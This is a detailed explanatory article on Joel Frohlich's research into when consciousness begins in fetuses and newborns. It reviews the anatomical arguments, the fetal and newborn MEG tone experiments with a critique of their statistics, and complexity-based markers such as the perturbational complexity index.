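# Joel Frohlich on when consciousness begins in fetuses and newborns

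## The question, and what brain anatomy says about the earliest possible start

Consciousness begins when a fetus or infant first has subjective experience. Nobody knows when that is. Researchers have defended dates from the second trimester to after the first birthday. Doctors who treat newborns have to act on some answer, because pain relief carries its own risks for an infant.

Joel Frohlich is a neuroscientist who has worked on the question at the University of Tübingen in Germany and at the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in California. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2018, according to the profile *About Joel Frohlich*. He looks for noninvasive ways to study the fetal brain, and he has written much of his work on infants with the philosopher Tim Bayne.

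Scientists who study consciousness in adults rely heavily on what people report, but infants cannot describe what they feel or follow an instruction, and adults typically remember nothing of their first year. Without this evidence, many doctors long assumed that newborns were capable only of nociception, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains is an automatic nerve response to harm without felt pain. Frohlich, in *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?*, recalls that surgeons were still operating on many infants without anaesthesia in the 1980s. General anaesthesia does bring a risk of breathing problems in infants, but Frohlich thinks anaesthetists either gave that risk too much weight or ignored the infant's suffering. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) note in *Markers of consciousness in infants* that around 2000, newborns in intensive care still routinely underwent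 procedures such as intubation without pain relief.

Frohlich and Bayne use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. They follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that an organism has conscious states if "there is something that it is like to be that organism". An infant is conscious by this definition if being that infant feels like anything at all, even if it cannot think about itself or inspect its own mind.

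Sceptics about newborns often ask how a baby could have any concept of "I". Frohlich replies that they are confusing having experiences with having a sense of self. Adults lose themselves in music, exercise or sex, and the sense of self disappears in some meditative states, yet these people are plainly having experiences. The comparison is imperfect because an adult absorbed in music still has a concept of self, even if it is not in use, while a newborn may never have had one. But the examples do put the burden on sceptics to explain why experience should require a self.

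Dates before birth are in weeks of gestational age, which doctors count from the mother's last menstrual period. Full term is about 40 weeks. Most of the brain data come from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity; magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures its magnetic fields; and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen in its blood.

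### Early-onset and late-onset views

In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) sort the existing positions into two camps. One is the late-onset view, which holds that consciousness requires cognitive capacities that children probably lack until at least their first birthday. Frohlich and Bayne cite two examples from the early 2000s. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a theory that ties experience to the ability to think about one's own mental states. The psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes asked how much "theory of mind", the understanding that people have mental states, a child needs to be consciously aware.

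Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues hold an early-onset view, on which consciousness is probably present at birth or shortly after and may arise in the third trimester. The philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira also holds this view, arguing in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* that the combined evidence from brain imaging and behaviour favours the view that newborns are conscious.

Frohlich cites a survey to support his claim that most of the field agrees. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, questioned 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019. Of these, 79.9% said that babies definitely or probably have consciousness. Monkeys, dogs and octopuses all scored higher. The question was about babies in general, though, and did not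 cover when in development consciousness starts.

For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) polled 247 people at two conferences in 2025 and included questions about timing. Of those polled, 75% said that newborns are typically conscious, and 9% said they are not. Answers to a separate question about self-consciousness were very different.

| When it first develops | Consciousness | Self-consciousness |
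|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of gestation | 13% | 4% |
| From about 24 weeks to birth | 44% | 6% |
| At birth | 10% | 2% |
| In the first six months | 13% | 22% |
| After about six months | 6% | 49% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 15% |

So most respondents seem to draw Frohlich's distinction. The figures also cast doubt on the picture of two camps. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues had described a range of opinion running from 24 weeks to about the first birthday. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers point out that few respondents now favor the late end of that range, while twice as many put the start before 24 weeks, which is outside it. The respondents were self-selected and made up only about a fifth of the people registered at the two conferences. Their answers are evidence of what researchers believe, but provide rather little evidence about infants.

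### The thalamocortical argument

The argument that consciousness begins no earlier than about 24 weeks is based on anatomy. According to most theories, consciousness requires the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to work together with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. Together they are called the thalamocortical system. The nerve fibres that carry those signals do not connect with the cortex until 24 to 26 weeks, so by these theories a younger fetus cannot be conscious. Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* that experience could begin at 26 weeks at the earliest.

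The spread between 24 and 26 weeks arises because the connection forms in stages, which Lagercrantz and Changeux describe in *The Emergence of Human Consciousness* (2009). Fibres from the thalamus start growing at around 12 to 16 weeks, reach the subplate, a layer just beneath the developing cortex, and stop there for some weeks. After 24 weeks they grow into the areas that handle touch, hearing and sight, and into the frontal cortex. From about 25 weeks they form synapses, the junctions at which neurons pass signals, in the deep layers of the cortex, and by full term they have reached their final destination in its fourth layer. Recordings from premature infants fit this timetable. At 24 or 25 weeks a touch produces only a slow, delayed response in the cortex, and the response gets faster as synapses build up. The auditory cortex begins to respond to sound at around 26 weeks.

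Recent authors mostly accept the date. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, put the connections at around week 25 and report that many researchers regard them as a foundational step. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues date the connections to 24–26 weeks of gestation, and give a range for the start of consciousness that runs from then to the first birthday. The psychologist Nadja Reissland (2026) seems to disagree about the connections in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, but she applies that range to the thalamocortical system, citing Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues for estimates that it starts functioning between 25 weeks of gestation and around one year of age. Frohlich allows that smell could be a minor exception, because nerves from the nose reach the cortex by a different route, but adds that nobody is sure a fetus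 can sniff in the womb.

Evidence from infants under spinal anaesthesia, which numbs the body by blocking nerve signals at the spinal cord, gives the argument some support. In a 2023 study by Mercado and colleagues, these infants' EEGs showed slow waves and spindles (short bursts of faster rhythm), the patterns of ordinary sleep. Frohlich and Bayne infer that a young brain depends on incoming sensation to stay conscious. They argue that if an infant drifts into a sleep-like state when most signals from the body stop, a second-trimester fetus, with a less mature brain and no sensory input to its cortex, could hardly be awake.

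This finding is only suggestive. The infants could still hear, and an infant whose brain receives fewer signals from the body may simply fall asleep. Sleep does not rule out experience either, since adults dream. The finding makes the conclusion more plausible only to someone who already accepts that the cortex matters.

Even if the argument is correct, 26 weeks is only a lower bound, because the argument is that thalamocortical connections are necessary for consciousness, not that they are sufficient. The electrical rhythms of the two hemispheres do not synchronise until about 34 weeks, when the long-range links within the cortex are forming. Lagercrantz and Changeux regard those links as the basis of conscious access, which implies a start about two months after the lower bound. Carruthers's theory puts the start after birth. Both positions are compatible with the bound, as is Frohlich's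 own guess of sometime near birth. He also notes that the third trimester is beyond the legal limit for abortion in the vast majority of jurisdictions where abortion is legal, and he does not think the evidence would or should restrict access.

### Arguments for an earlier start

The bound fails if experience does not need the cortex. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that structures below the cortex might be enough for awareness of pain. Frohlich answers that this is not currently the consensus view. That is true, but the view has too much support to be dismissed for that reason. When Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked about the main neural basis of infant consciousness, allowing more than one answer, 28% chose subcortical systems, 42% chose the sensory cortex, and 42% were agnostic.

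In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) set out the subcortical case in detail. They treat consciousness as fundamentally the capacity to feel, and place it in two systems of the upper brainstem. The ascending reticular activating system keeps the brain awake, and the periaqueductal gray, on their account, gives wakefulness its pleasant or unpleasant tone. Damage to the arousal system causes coma, and large lesions of the periaqueductal gray abolish nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several mammals, but severe damage confined to the cortex leaves wakefulness and emotional responses intact. The brainstem has its basic structure by the middle weeks of pregnancy.

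The coma evidence shows that consciousness needs the brainstem. This is compatible with the view that it also needs the cortex, since much of the arousal system's effect comes from activating the cortex. The case that consciousness doesn't need the cortex therefore depends on patients and animals with cortical damage. They remain awake and show outward emotion, but whether they feel anything is disputed. This disagreement makes little difference to the date. Sal-Sarria and colleagues suggest that a primitive form of feeling may emerge during the third trimester, so even a theory that rejects Frohlich's main premise does not clearly put the start of consciousness before his bound.

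In *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero*, Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024) make a bolder proposal based on ultrasound studies of fetal movement. Between 14 and 22 weeks, fetuses move their hands more slowly toward their eyes than toward their mouths. Fetuses with a twin move differently depending on whether they touch themselves, the placenta or the twin. From 19 weeks, some fetuses open their mouths before the hand arrives. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica conclude that second-trimester fetuses anticipate what their movements will feel like, and they interpret this as an early form of awareness that depends on the brainstem and precedes any sensory activity in the cortex.

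Frohlich and Bayne reply that such an early date seems incompatible with the common view that the thalamocortical system underlies consciousness, and they point again to the infants under spinal anaesthesia. This reply is weak because Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica do not share the common view. A better answer is that anticipation in movement does not require experience, since adults adjust their grip and their step all the time without noticing. When Francken and colleagues asked which functions can run unconsciously, motor responses ranked first. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica also concede that further work has to establish the link between these early perceptions and subjective experience.

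Reissland makes a more cautious case, based on behaviour, for "elements" of consciousness in the fetus. Between 24 and 36 weeks, opening the mouth before a touch becomes around 8% more common with each week. Fetuses whose mothers swallowed capsules of kale powder made more cry-like faces than those whose mothers took carrot. The kale group made fewer of these faces at 36 weeks than at 32, which suggests they had grown used to the bitter flavour. Reissland acknowledges that telling reflexes from intentional acts remains the fundamental challenge. Nearly all of this behaviour comes after 24 weeks, so it does not change the anatomical bound.

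Frohlich thinks a fetus of under 24 weeks is probably in a state like deep sleep, though he does not entirely rule out experience. If it is conscious, he suspects that its consciousness has no content, a kind of state the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described. With no sensation to mark out time or space, Frohlich writes, everything would be timeless and empty. He also raises the possibility of several minds in one fetus, because the networks of a fetal brain are poorly joined up and each well-connected region might have a separate "island of awareness". He calls all of this highly speculative. Accounts of contentless awareness come from adults, often experienced meditators, whose thalamocortical systems are fully grown, so they show at most that such a state is possible for a mature brain.

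### Reasons to expect a later start

The fetus may remain asleep for weeks after connections to the cortex are in place. Lagercrantz and Changeux argue that it is asleep and unconscious almost all the time, partly because of conditions in the womb. Fetal blood is low in oxygen, and the placenta supplies pregnanolone, a steroid with anaesthetic effects, and prostaglandin D2, which induces sleep. Pinching a fetal sheep makes it less active rather than waking it. According to Scientific American's *When Does Consciousness Arise in Human Babies?*, a fetal lamb begins to move and breathe continuously if experimenters close off the umbilical cord but maintain the oxygen supply. A human newborn typically stays awake for about two hours after delivery, with its eyes wide open.

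Frohlich accepts that these chemicals hold back wakefulness even after sensory signals reach the cortex. This weakens the case for experience in the womb, but a fetus could still have the capacity for it. An infant born at 28 weeks is no longer connected to the placenta, and Lagercrantz and Changeux think the preterm infant has a minimal level of consciousness, roughly comparable to that of a rat or mouse. A fetus of the same age, with much the same brain, could be unconscious only because it is sedated. Distinct sleep states appear at about 32 weeks, including active sleep, the counterpart of the stage in which adults dream most vividly. Whether fetuses dream is unknown, but in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, Frohlich wonders whether they might dream of the taste of amniotic fluid.

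Consciousness could start even later because of a change in brain chemistry. GABA is a neurotransmitter, a chemical neurons use to affect each other. It makes neurons less likely to fire in the mature brain, but it can make them more likely to fire in the immature brain. This effect reverses once neurons produce KCC2, a protein that lowers the concentration of chloride inside them. Frohlich compares a brain without proper inhibition to a committee that says yes to everything. Such a brain could not sustain the complex activity that usually accompanies consciousness. He dates the change to the first weeks or even months of life, so newborns might not be conscious yet.

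He is not convinced by this. Measurements of complexity around birth conflict on whether it rises or falls, and nobody has shown that GABA causes the changes. The timing is also doubtful. Lagercrantz and Changeux place the switch shortly before or around birth, depending on the brain area. If they are right, the objection applies almost entirely to fetuses.

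## Experiments with unexpected tones in newborns and fetuses

Anatomy limits how early consciousness could begin, but it cannot show that a particular fetus or newborn is conscious. Researchers therefore look for markers of consciousness, which are measurable signs that accompany consciousness in adults and can be tested for in someone who cannot report their experience. Frohlich and Bayne think that the local-global task, a listening test, provides perhaps the most direct, though still preliminary, evidence that newborns are conscious. Julia Moser and colleagues in Tübingen gave this test to newborns and fetuses in two studies. Frohlich is not an author of either study, but his 2023 paper on perinatal experience draws on both, and Moser is one of his co-authors on *Consciousness in the cradle*.

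### The local-global task

Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced the task in 2009 to look for signs of consciousness in unresponsive patients. In the Tübingen version, the listener hears sequences of four tones, each at one of two pitches, standard (s) or deviant (d). Each tone lasts 0.2 seconds, and each sequence lasts two seconds, followed by 1.7 seconds of silence.

A block starts with 30 repetitions of one sequence, which set the rule. Of the next 180 sequences, three quarters follow the rule and a quarter break it. For example, if the standard tone is low and the deviant is high, the rule in one block is four low tones (ssss), and the surprise is three low tones and a high one (sssD, where the capital marks the break). In another block, the rule is three low tones and a high one (sssd). A listener who has learned this rule expects the high tone at the end, so four low tones (sssS) are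 a surprise, although all four are alike.

| Rule of the block | Rare sequence | Does the last tone differ from the three before it? | Does the sequence break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssss | sssD | Yes | Yes |
| sssd | sssS | No | Yes |

A change of tone within a sequence is a local deviant, and a sequence that breaks its block's rule is a global deviant. Researchers measure the global effect by comparing the brain's responses to the two rare sequences with its responses to the two frequent ones. The rare and frequent pairs each include both tone patterns, so the pitches alone cannot produce a difference.

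### Why a late response might indicate consciousness

In awake adults, an unexpected sound produces an early response after 100 to 250 milliseconds, mostly in the auditory cortex. A slower wave, the P300, starts around 300 milliseconds and involves a much wider network. Bekinschtein and colleagues found that local deviants produced the early response even in distracted listeners and comatose patients. Global deviants produced a P300 in healthy people who noticed them, but not in patients who were awake and unresponsive.

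Bekinschtein and colleagues argued that the brain can detect a local deviant by comparing a tone with the few tones just before it, but that to detect a global deviant, it has to retain a whole sequence for several seconds and compare the new sequence with it. They took this longer memory to be a sign of conscious processing.

Sleep provides a good test of this idea. Strauss, Sitta and colleagues (2015), in *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep*, recorded adults' brain responses to sequences of five vowels before, during and after a morning nap. The volunteers pressed a button when they noticed a rare sequence. In the lightest stage of sleep, people drift in and out of responsiveness. The global response continued while the sleepers still pressed the button and disappeared when they stopped. It was also missing in deeper sleep and in REM sleep, the stage with the most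 vivid dreams.

People dreaming in REM sleep have experiences but show no global effect. The effect therefore seems to track awareness of the sounds, and its absence does not show that a subject is unconscious. Similarly, *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* (2023) found that healthy people who simply listened to the sequences showed a global effect in pupil size only if they had consciously worked out the rule.

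Whether the effect can occur without consciousness is disputed. In *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, Pelentritou, Cataldi and colleagues (2024) write that their group had detected it in 5 of 24 comatose patients on the first day after cardiac arrest, when conscious access to sound is extremely unlikely. They planned a new test with 30 patients and predicted that the effect would appear again.

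Passos-Ferreira argues that newborns probably detect global deviants consciously, because nobody has observed unconscious detection elsewhere. The coma results contradict that premise, unless some of those patients were conscious or the five detections were false positives. The same analysis found the effect in only 2 of 10 healthy people who listened passively, about the same proportion as in coma. So the test, at least with this analysis, can miss consciousness in individual subjects and may not distinguish conscious from unconscious listeners at all. The evidence from sleepers is stronger because Strauss and colleagues compared the same people in different states.

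### Three-month-olds and newborns

Basirat, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2014), in *A hierarchy of cortical responses to sequence violations in three-month-old infants*, adapted the task for 29 infants aged 11 to 15 weeks. The infants sat on a parent's lap and watched faces mouthing the vowels they heard, which kept them awake and attentive. A changed vowel produced an early response at around 300 milliseconds. Rare sequences produced a slow wave over the front of the head at 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, even when all four vowels were the same. The response to four identical vowels matters most because it is hard to explain unless the infant's brain has registered that the last one should have been different.

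The infant wave looks quite different from the adult P300, which is positive, strongest towards the back of the head, and far quicker. Researchers treat the two as counterparts because both follow an earlier mismatch response and both seem to depend on being awake. A 2002 study by Friederici and colleagues found the infant wave after a changed sound only in infants who were awake. The analogy is reasonable, but it adds a step to the inference, because one has to accept both that the P300 indicates consciousness in adults and that a different-looking wave indicates it in infants.

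For *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*, Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2020) recruited 33 newborns and obtained usable data from 20 of them, aged 13 to 59 days. Each infant lay in a cradle on an MEG device with an earphone over one ear. Based on earlier infant studies, the team decided in advance to look for the early response 200 to 400 milliseconds after the fourth tone and the late response 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after it.

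The local effect was clear in the early window (p < 0.001). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance alone were at work, and researchers usually count anything under 0.05 as significant. In the late window, where the global effect should have appeared, rare and frequent sequences produced practically the same response (p = 0.893).

Moser and colleagues searched the whole 1,200 milliseconds after the fourth tone, using the 15 infants who had data from both kinds of block. Global deviants and standards differed in two short periods, at 80 to 115 milliseconds and at 720 to 745 milliseconds. The earlier difference came entirely from sssD, the sequence with the rarest tone. The team also tested whether the later difference depended on the infants' state. Heart rate varies more when an infant is awake or in active sleep than in quiet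 sleep, so they compared the five infants with the most variable heart rates to the five with the least variable. The five with the most variable heart rates had a large global effect in the later period, while the other five had none.

Moser and colleagues describe this part of their work as a source of ideas that still need confirmation, and they did not correct it for the number of tests. The window is only 25 milliseconds wide, and the team picked it because the responses differed there, so some difference among the infants was guaranteed. The split by heart rate is more informative, since the choice of window did not determine which infants would show the effect, but it is based on ten infants. Across all 20, heart-rate variability correlated significantly with the global effect in the ssss blocks but not in the sssd blocks, which contain the more telling surprise, a sequence of identical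 tones.

It is also uncertain whether the infants were awake, because heart rate does not distinguish wakefulness from active sleep. Awake babies tend to move, which ruins MEG recordings, so the sample was probably skewed towards sleeping infants. If the responsive infants were in active sleep, they showed an effect that adults lose in REM sleep, and the adult findings would be a poor guide to what the effect means in infants. Moser and colleagues suggest that infants may have brief, unnoticed arousals, or that their sleep may be fundamentally different from adult sleep.

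Later summaries tend to omit these details. Frohlich and Bayne give the study's main finding as a "P300-like MEG response to global auditory oddballs" in newborns, without mentioning that the planned test found no effect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise reports P300-like responses in newborns. Passos-Ferreira mentions heart rate, but describes the infants as awake and in their first week of life, although the youngest was 13 days old. The planned test, which was negative, is the better guide to whether newborns in general show the effect. The exploratory result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with infants known to be awake.

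### Recording a fetus

Fetal MEG measures brain activity through the mother's abdomen, which rests against a curved array of 156 magnetic sensors in a shielded room. Researchers use ultrasound to locate the fetus's head before the recording and to check afterwards that it has not moved far. A sound balloon between the abdomen and the sensors plays the tones at 90 decibels, and they reach the fetus at about 60. The heartbeats of mother and fetus interfere heavily with the brain signal, so software detects and subtracts them. The researchers then keep the data from the ten sensors that best pick up the remaining signal.

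In *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*, Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2021) measured 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks this way, some up to four times, but could detect brain activity in only 43. The strength of the signal depended on the fetus's size and position, so the team compared tones within a sequence, subtracting the response to the third tone from the response to the fourth. The response normally shrinks as a tone repeats, so a larger response to the fourth tone suggests that the brain has registered something new.

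The team found no effects between 50 and 350 milliseconds after the fourth tone. Between 350 and 650 milliseconds, the difference was larger for sequences that broke the block's rule (the global effect, p = 0.034). They found no local effect. When the team divided the recordings by age, the global effect was significant at 35 to 40 weeks (p = 0.011) but not at 25 to 34 weeks (p = 0.556).

*New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, Frohlich's popular account, likens this response to the fetus saying "Huh?". Moser and colleagues conclude that fetuses in the last weeks of pregnancy can learn the global rule, and that consciousness therefore probably does not start with birth. They also stress that their analysis was exploratory. They had little earlier work on fetuses to guide their predictions and did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. Testing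 two rules in two time windows makes at least four tests, and the main result does not meet the threshold of 0.0125 that a simple correction for four tests would require.

### Does the ability appear at week 35?

The data do not establish that the fetal response is present from 35 weeks, although Frohlich and Bayne describe it that way. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ, particularly if the recordings are noisy. To show that older fetuses respond more strongly to the rule, Moser and colleagues needed a significant interaction between age and rule, but its p-value was 0.14. They also chose week 35 as the boundary to get two groups of similar size, and they say their results cannot date the beginning of consciousness to that week.

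Moser and colleagues found a weak linear trend with age. In the sssd blocks the global effect rose slightly as fetuses got older, but not significantly (p = 0.087), and in the ssss blocks it hardly changed. The response to the frequent sequence sssd, however, reliably got smaller with age. They suggest that older fetuses had learned to expect the high tone at the end. This fits their other results, though a fetus that had simply got used to a sound it had heard many times might respond the same way.

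The comparisons between individual sequences are also mixed. In the older fetuses, sssD produced a larger response than sssd, but this could reflect how rare the high tone was, since it makes up about 6% of the tones in one kind of block and 19% in the other. It is more impressive that sssS produced a larger response than sssd, because an unchanged tone had more effect than a changed one. This is hard to explain unless the fetal brain had picked up something about the sequences. But the cleanest comparison, between rare and frequent versions of four identical tones, was not significant, even though it had been in Basirat's three-month-olds.

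As in the newborns, the effect appeared mainly in recordings with variable heart rates. Among the older fetuses, it was strong in the most variable third of recordings (p = 0.004) and undetectable in the least variable third. Moser and colleagues argue that this challenges the view that the womb keeps a fetus asleep and shuts out the outside world. The result suggests that an active fetus processes sound differently from a quiet one, but it does not show that the active fetus was awake, because it may have been in active sleep.

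The pattern also appeared in heart rate, which is some reassurance that the effect is real. But this is not quite an independent replication, because every newborn in the earlier paper had already taken part in a fetal study with the same task. The timing is also odd.

| Subjects | Number analysed | Local effect | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetuses, 25–40 weeks | 43 | None found | 350–650 ms |
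| Newborns, 13–59 days | 20 | Yes | None in the planned window; 720–745 ms in an exploratory analysis |
| Infants, 11–15 weeks | 29 | Yes | 900–1,200 ms, with an earlier effect at around 300 ms |

A single maturing process should get faster with age, but these late responses seem to get slower. The three-month-olds watched faces and heard vowels, which may explain their timing. But fetuses and newborns heard the same tones, and the search through the newborn data found no global effect between 350 and 650 milliseconds. The fetal analysis stopped at 650 milliseconds, so it could not have detected a response like the newborns'. The two studies may have picked up different processes, or at least one of the effects may be due to chance.

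### Four tones or one sound?

The neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, a co-author of both the newborn study and the study of three-month-olds, bases an objection on the missing local effect in fetuses. As Frohlich and Bayne report it, the fetuses may have fused the frequent sequence into a single stimulus. A fetus that hears sssd as one long sound would not need a rule about sequences to detect the global deviant, because it would hear the same sound repeated and then a different one. The global deviant would then be a local deviant on a longer timescale, and local deviants produce responses in unconscious people too.

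Adults may do something similar with familiar sequences. Strauss and colleagues found that the global effect disappeared during sleep, except for a brief, early response to sequences that the volunteers had heard many times before the nap. They suggest that the brain had stored the sequence as a single template, like a word, and so could detect a mismatch automatically. Those vowel sequences had become familiar while the listeners were awake, and it is not known whether a fetus could fuse tones spread over two seconds. But the objection depends only on this being possible, and it explains why a fetus would respond to the harder pattern and not to the easier one.

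Frohlich and Bayne accept that the fetal finding is arguably not a local-global effect. They keep it in their list of evidence but note that fetuses responded only to global deviants, and they call consciousness before birth speculative. This concession matters because the case for treating the response as a marker of consciousness depended on the difference between the local and global levels.

Another explanation for the missing local effect, according to Moser and colleagues, is that wide time windows may have blurred it. Earlier fetal MEG studies with simpler tone sequences had also detected responses in only 60 to 66% of fetuses. Preterm infants respond to local changes at 28 to 32 weeks, so the fetuses should have been able to as well. If the method missed the local effect, the fusion objection loses its main support. But recordings too insensitive to detect the easier response are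 also weak evidence for a global effect with an uncorrected p-value of 0.034.

One way forward is to find out whether fetuses hear tones separately. The programme of NYU's *Infant Consciousness Conference* lists a talk by Frohlich on using MEG frequency tagging to test whether fetuses perceive rapid stimuli individually. In this method, researchers present stimuli at a steady rate and look for brain activity at the same rate.

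A fetus might hear each tone and learn the rule without conscious experience. Xiao, Robertson and Emberson (2025) studied sleeping newborns in *Evidence of Top‐Down Sensory Prediction in Neonates Within 2 Days of Birth*, pairing a sound with a visual stimulus and then occasionally leaving out the visual stimulus. They measured activity in the occipital lobe, which handles vision, and report evidence that the newborns' brains predicted what was coming. The experiment did not use the local-global task, but if newborns can form predictions in their sleep, a response to a broken prediction is not enough to show that they are awake and aware of the sounds.

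In *Perceptual awareness in human infants* (2024), Dehaene-Lambertz concludes that adult-like brain signatures are evidence of conscious perception in the second half of the first year. She finds the evidence before five months less solid, mainly because studies are few, but does not rule out short periods of conscious perception before term. Passos-Ferreira points out that anyone who accepts the tone experiments as evidence for newborns should apply the same reasoning to fetuses after 35 weeks. Doubts about what the fetal response means are also a reason for more caution about the newborn response.

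Moser and colleagues propose testing preterm infants of the same ages, whose brain signals are easier to record. They also suggest measuring the complexity of the fetal signal, which does not require guessing when a response will occur. Frohlich has since done this with the Tübingen recordings.

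## Measuring the complexity of the brain's response

The tone experiments look for one particular response, which adults stop producing even during vivid dreams. In their 2023 paper, Frohlich and colleagues propose a marker that might avoid this problem by measuring how complex the brain's response to a stimulus is, whether or not the listener has followed a rule. They adapted it from the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues developed in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior* (2013) for unresponsive patients.

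Casali and colleagues start from two features of experience. Any experience differs from a huge number of others the person could have had, and it is a whole that cannot be divided into independent parts. They infer that a conscious brain needs regions that do different things and also affect one another. This idea draws heavily on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Researchers can test whether PCI works without accepting the theory.

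### How the index works

Researchers call the method "zap-and-zip" because they zap the brain with a magnetic pulse and then compress the record of its response, much as a computer zips a file.

1. A magnetic coil on the head delivers a pulse that activates a small area of the cortex. EEG electrodes record the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.
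2. From the averaged EEG, they estimate the electrical current in each patch of cortex and test whether the pulse changed it significantly.
3. They fill in a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment. A cell is 1 if the patch was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not.
4. They compress the table with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which measures how much of it is repetition.
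5. They normalise the result, so that they can compare tables with different amounts of activity.

The compression step is simple enough to do by hand on a short string. The algorithm reads from left to right, extending each chunk one digit at a time until the chunk has not appeared earlier in the string, and then starts the next chunk.

| String | Split into chunks | Number of chunks |
|---|---|---|
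| 010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 0101010101 | 3 |
| 010011101000 | 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000 | 6 |

In the first string, everything after the first two digits repeats the string from its beginning, so the third chunk never becomes new and runs to the end. In the second string, 10 has appeared before but 101 has not, so the fifth chunk ends there. The first string would still have three chunks if its pattern continued for a thousand digits, while an irregular string would keep gaining chunks as it got longer.

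The measure must be normalised because a table that is nearly all zeros compresses well simply because it has few ones. Casali and colleagues correct for this using the table's source entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. H is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and approaches 0 when either is rare. After an adjustment for the table's size, a PCI close to 1 would mean that the table is about as irregular as a random one with the same share of ones.

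When one volunteer was awake, the pulse set off activity that spread to many regions, which became active at different times, and PCI was 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief, local response, and PCI was 0.21. A much stronger pulse during deep sleep did spread across the cortex, but the regions all responded in the same way for a few hundred milliseconds, and PCI was still only 0.23. A measure of how far the activity spread would not have distinguished this last response from the waking one.

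### Accuracy in adults

Casali and colleagues tested PCI on 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries.

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in: conscious but almost completely paralysed (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking (1 volunteer) | 0.46 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 0.32–0.49 |
| Partial sedation with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
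| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| General anaesthesia or deep sedation | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state: awake but apparently unaware (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |

The highest score from an unconscious volunteer was well below the lowest score from one who was awake. The dreamer's result is the most relevant to infants, who sleep most of the time. It comes from only one person, but PCI is also high under ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves people unresponsive while they have vivid dreams. In a later benchmark of 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, PCI classified all of them correctly, though researchers used the same group to set the cutoff.

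*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) tested that cutoff on a new sample of 24 patients. Of the 12 who were minimally conscious, 11 scored above it. So did 4 of the 11 who showed no behavioural signs of awareness. These four might have been conscious but unable to show it, or PCI might have been wrong about them, and they could not report which was true. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), a newer version of the index also helps to predict which patients will recover consciousness, which gives some support to the possibility that the four were conscious.

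The same uncertainty would apply to every infant. The cutoff is meaningful in adults because healthy volunteers woke up and said what they had experienced. Infants can't do this, so researchers would have to assume that a cutoff calibrated on adult brains applies to a brain that is still developing.

### Replacing the pulse with a beep

PCI in its original form is not an option for infants anyway. Frohlich and Bayne write that magnetic stimulation should not be used on very young, developing brains, for ethical reasons. The 2023 paper therefore proposes a sensory perturbational complexity index (sPCI), in which a sound, a flash of light or a smell takes the place of the magnetic pulse. The authors call these versions "beep-and-zip", "flash-and-zip" and "sniff-and-zip". They hope to use sPCI with EEG, MEG or fMRI to infer at what age, and in which states of sleep or waking, consciousness emerges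 once the thalamocortical connections are in place. (*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* also uses the abbreviation sPCI, but for a "simulation PCI", which is a different measure.)

Frohlich and Bayne suggest presenting an odour to an infant and recording both the sniff and the complexity of the brain's response. Smell is a practical stimulus because newborns prefer the odour of their mother's breast, and researchers have proposed sniffing in response to odours as a sign of consciousness in brain-injured adults.

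The main difficulty with sPCI is that it relies on the senses. The title of Casali's paper describes an index "independent of sensory processing", which Casali and colleagues wanted because an injured patient can be conscious but cut off from the outside world. A magnetic pulse acts on the cortex directly, whereas a beep has to pass through the ear, the brainstem and the thalamus first, and a fault anywhere along this route will weaken or simplify the response. A deaf adult could score close to zero on a beep-and-zip test while fully conscious.

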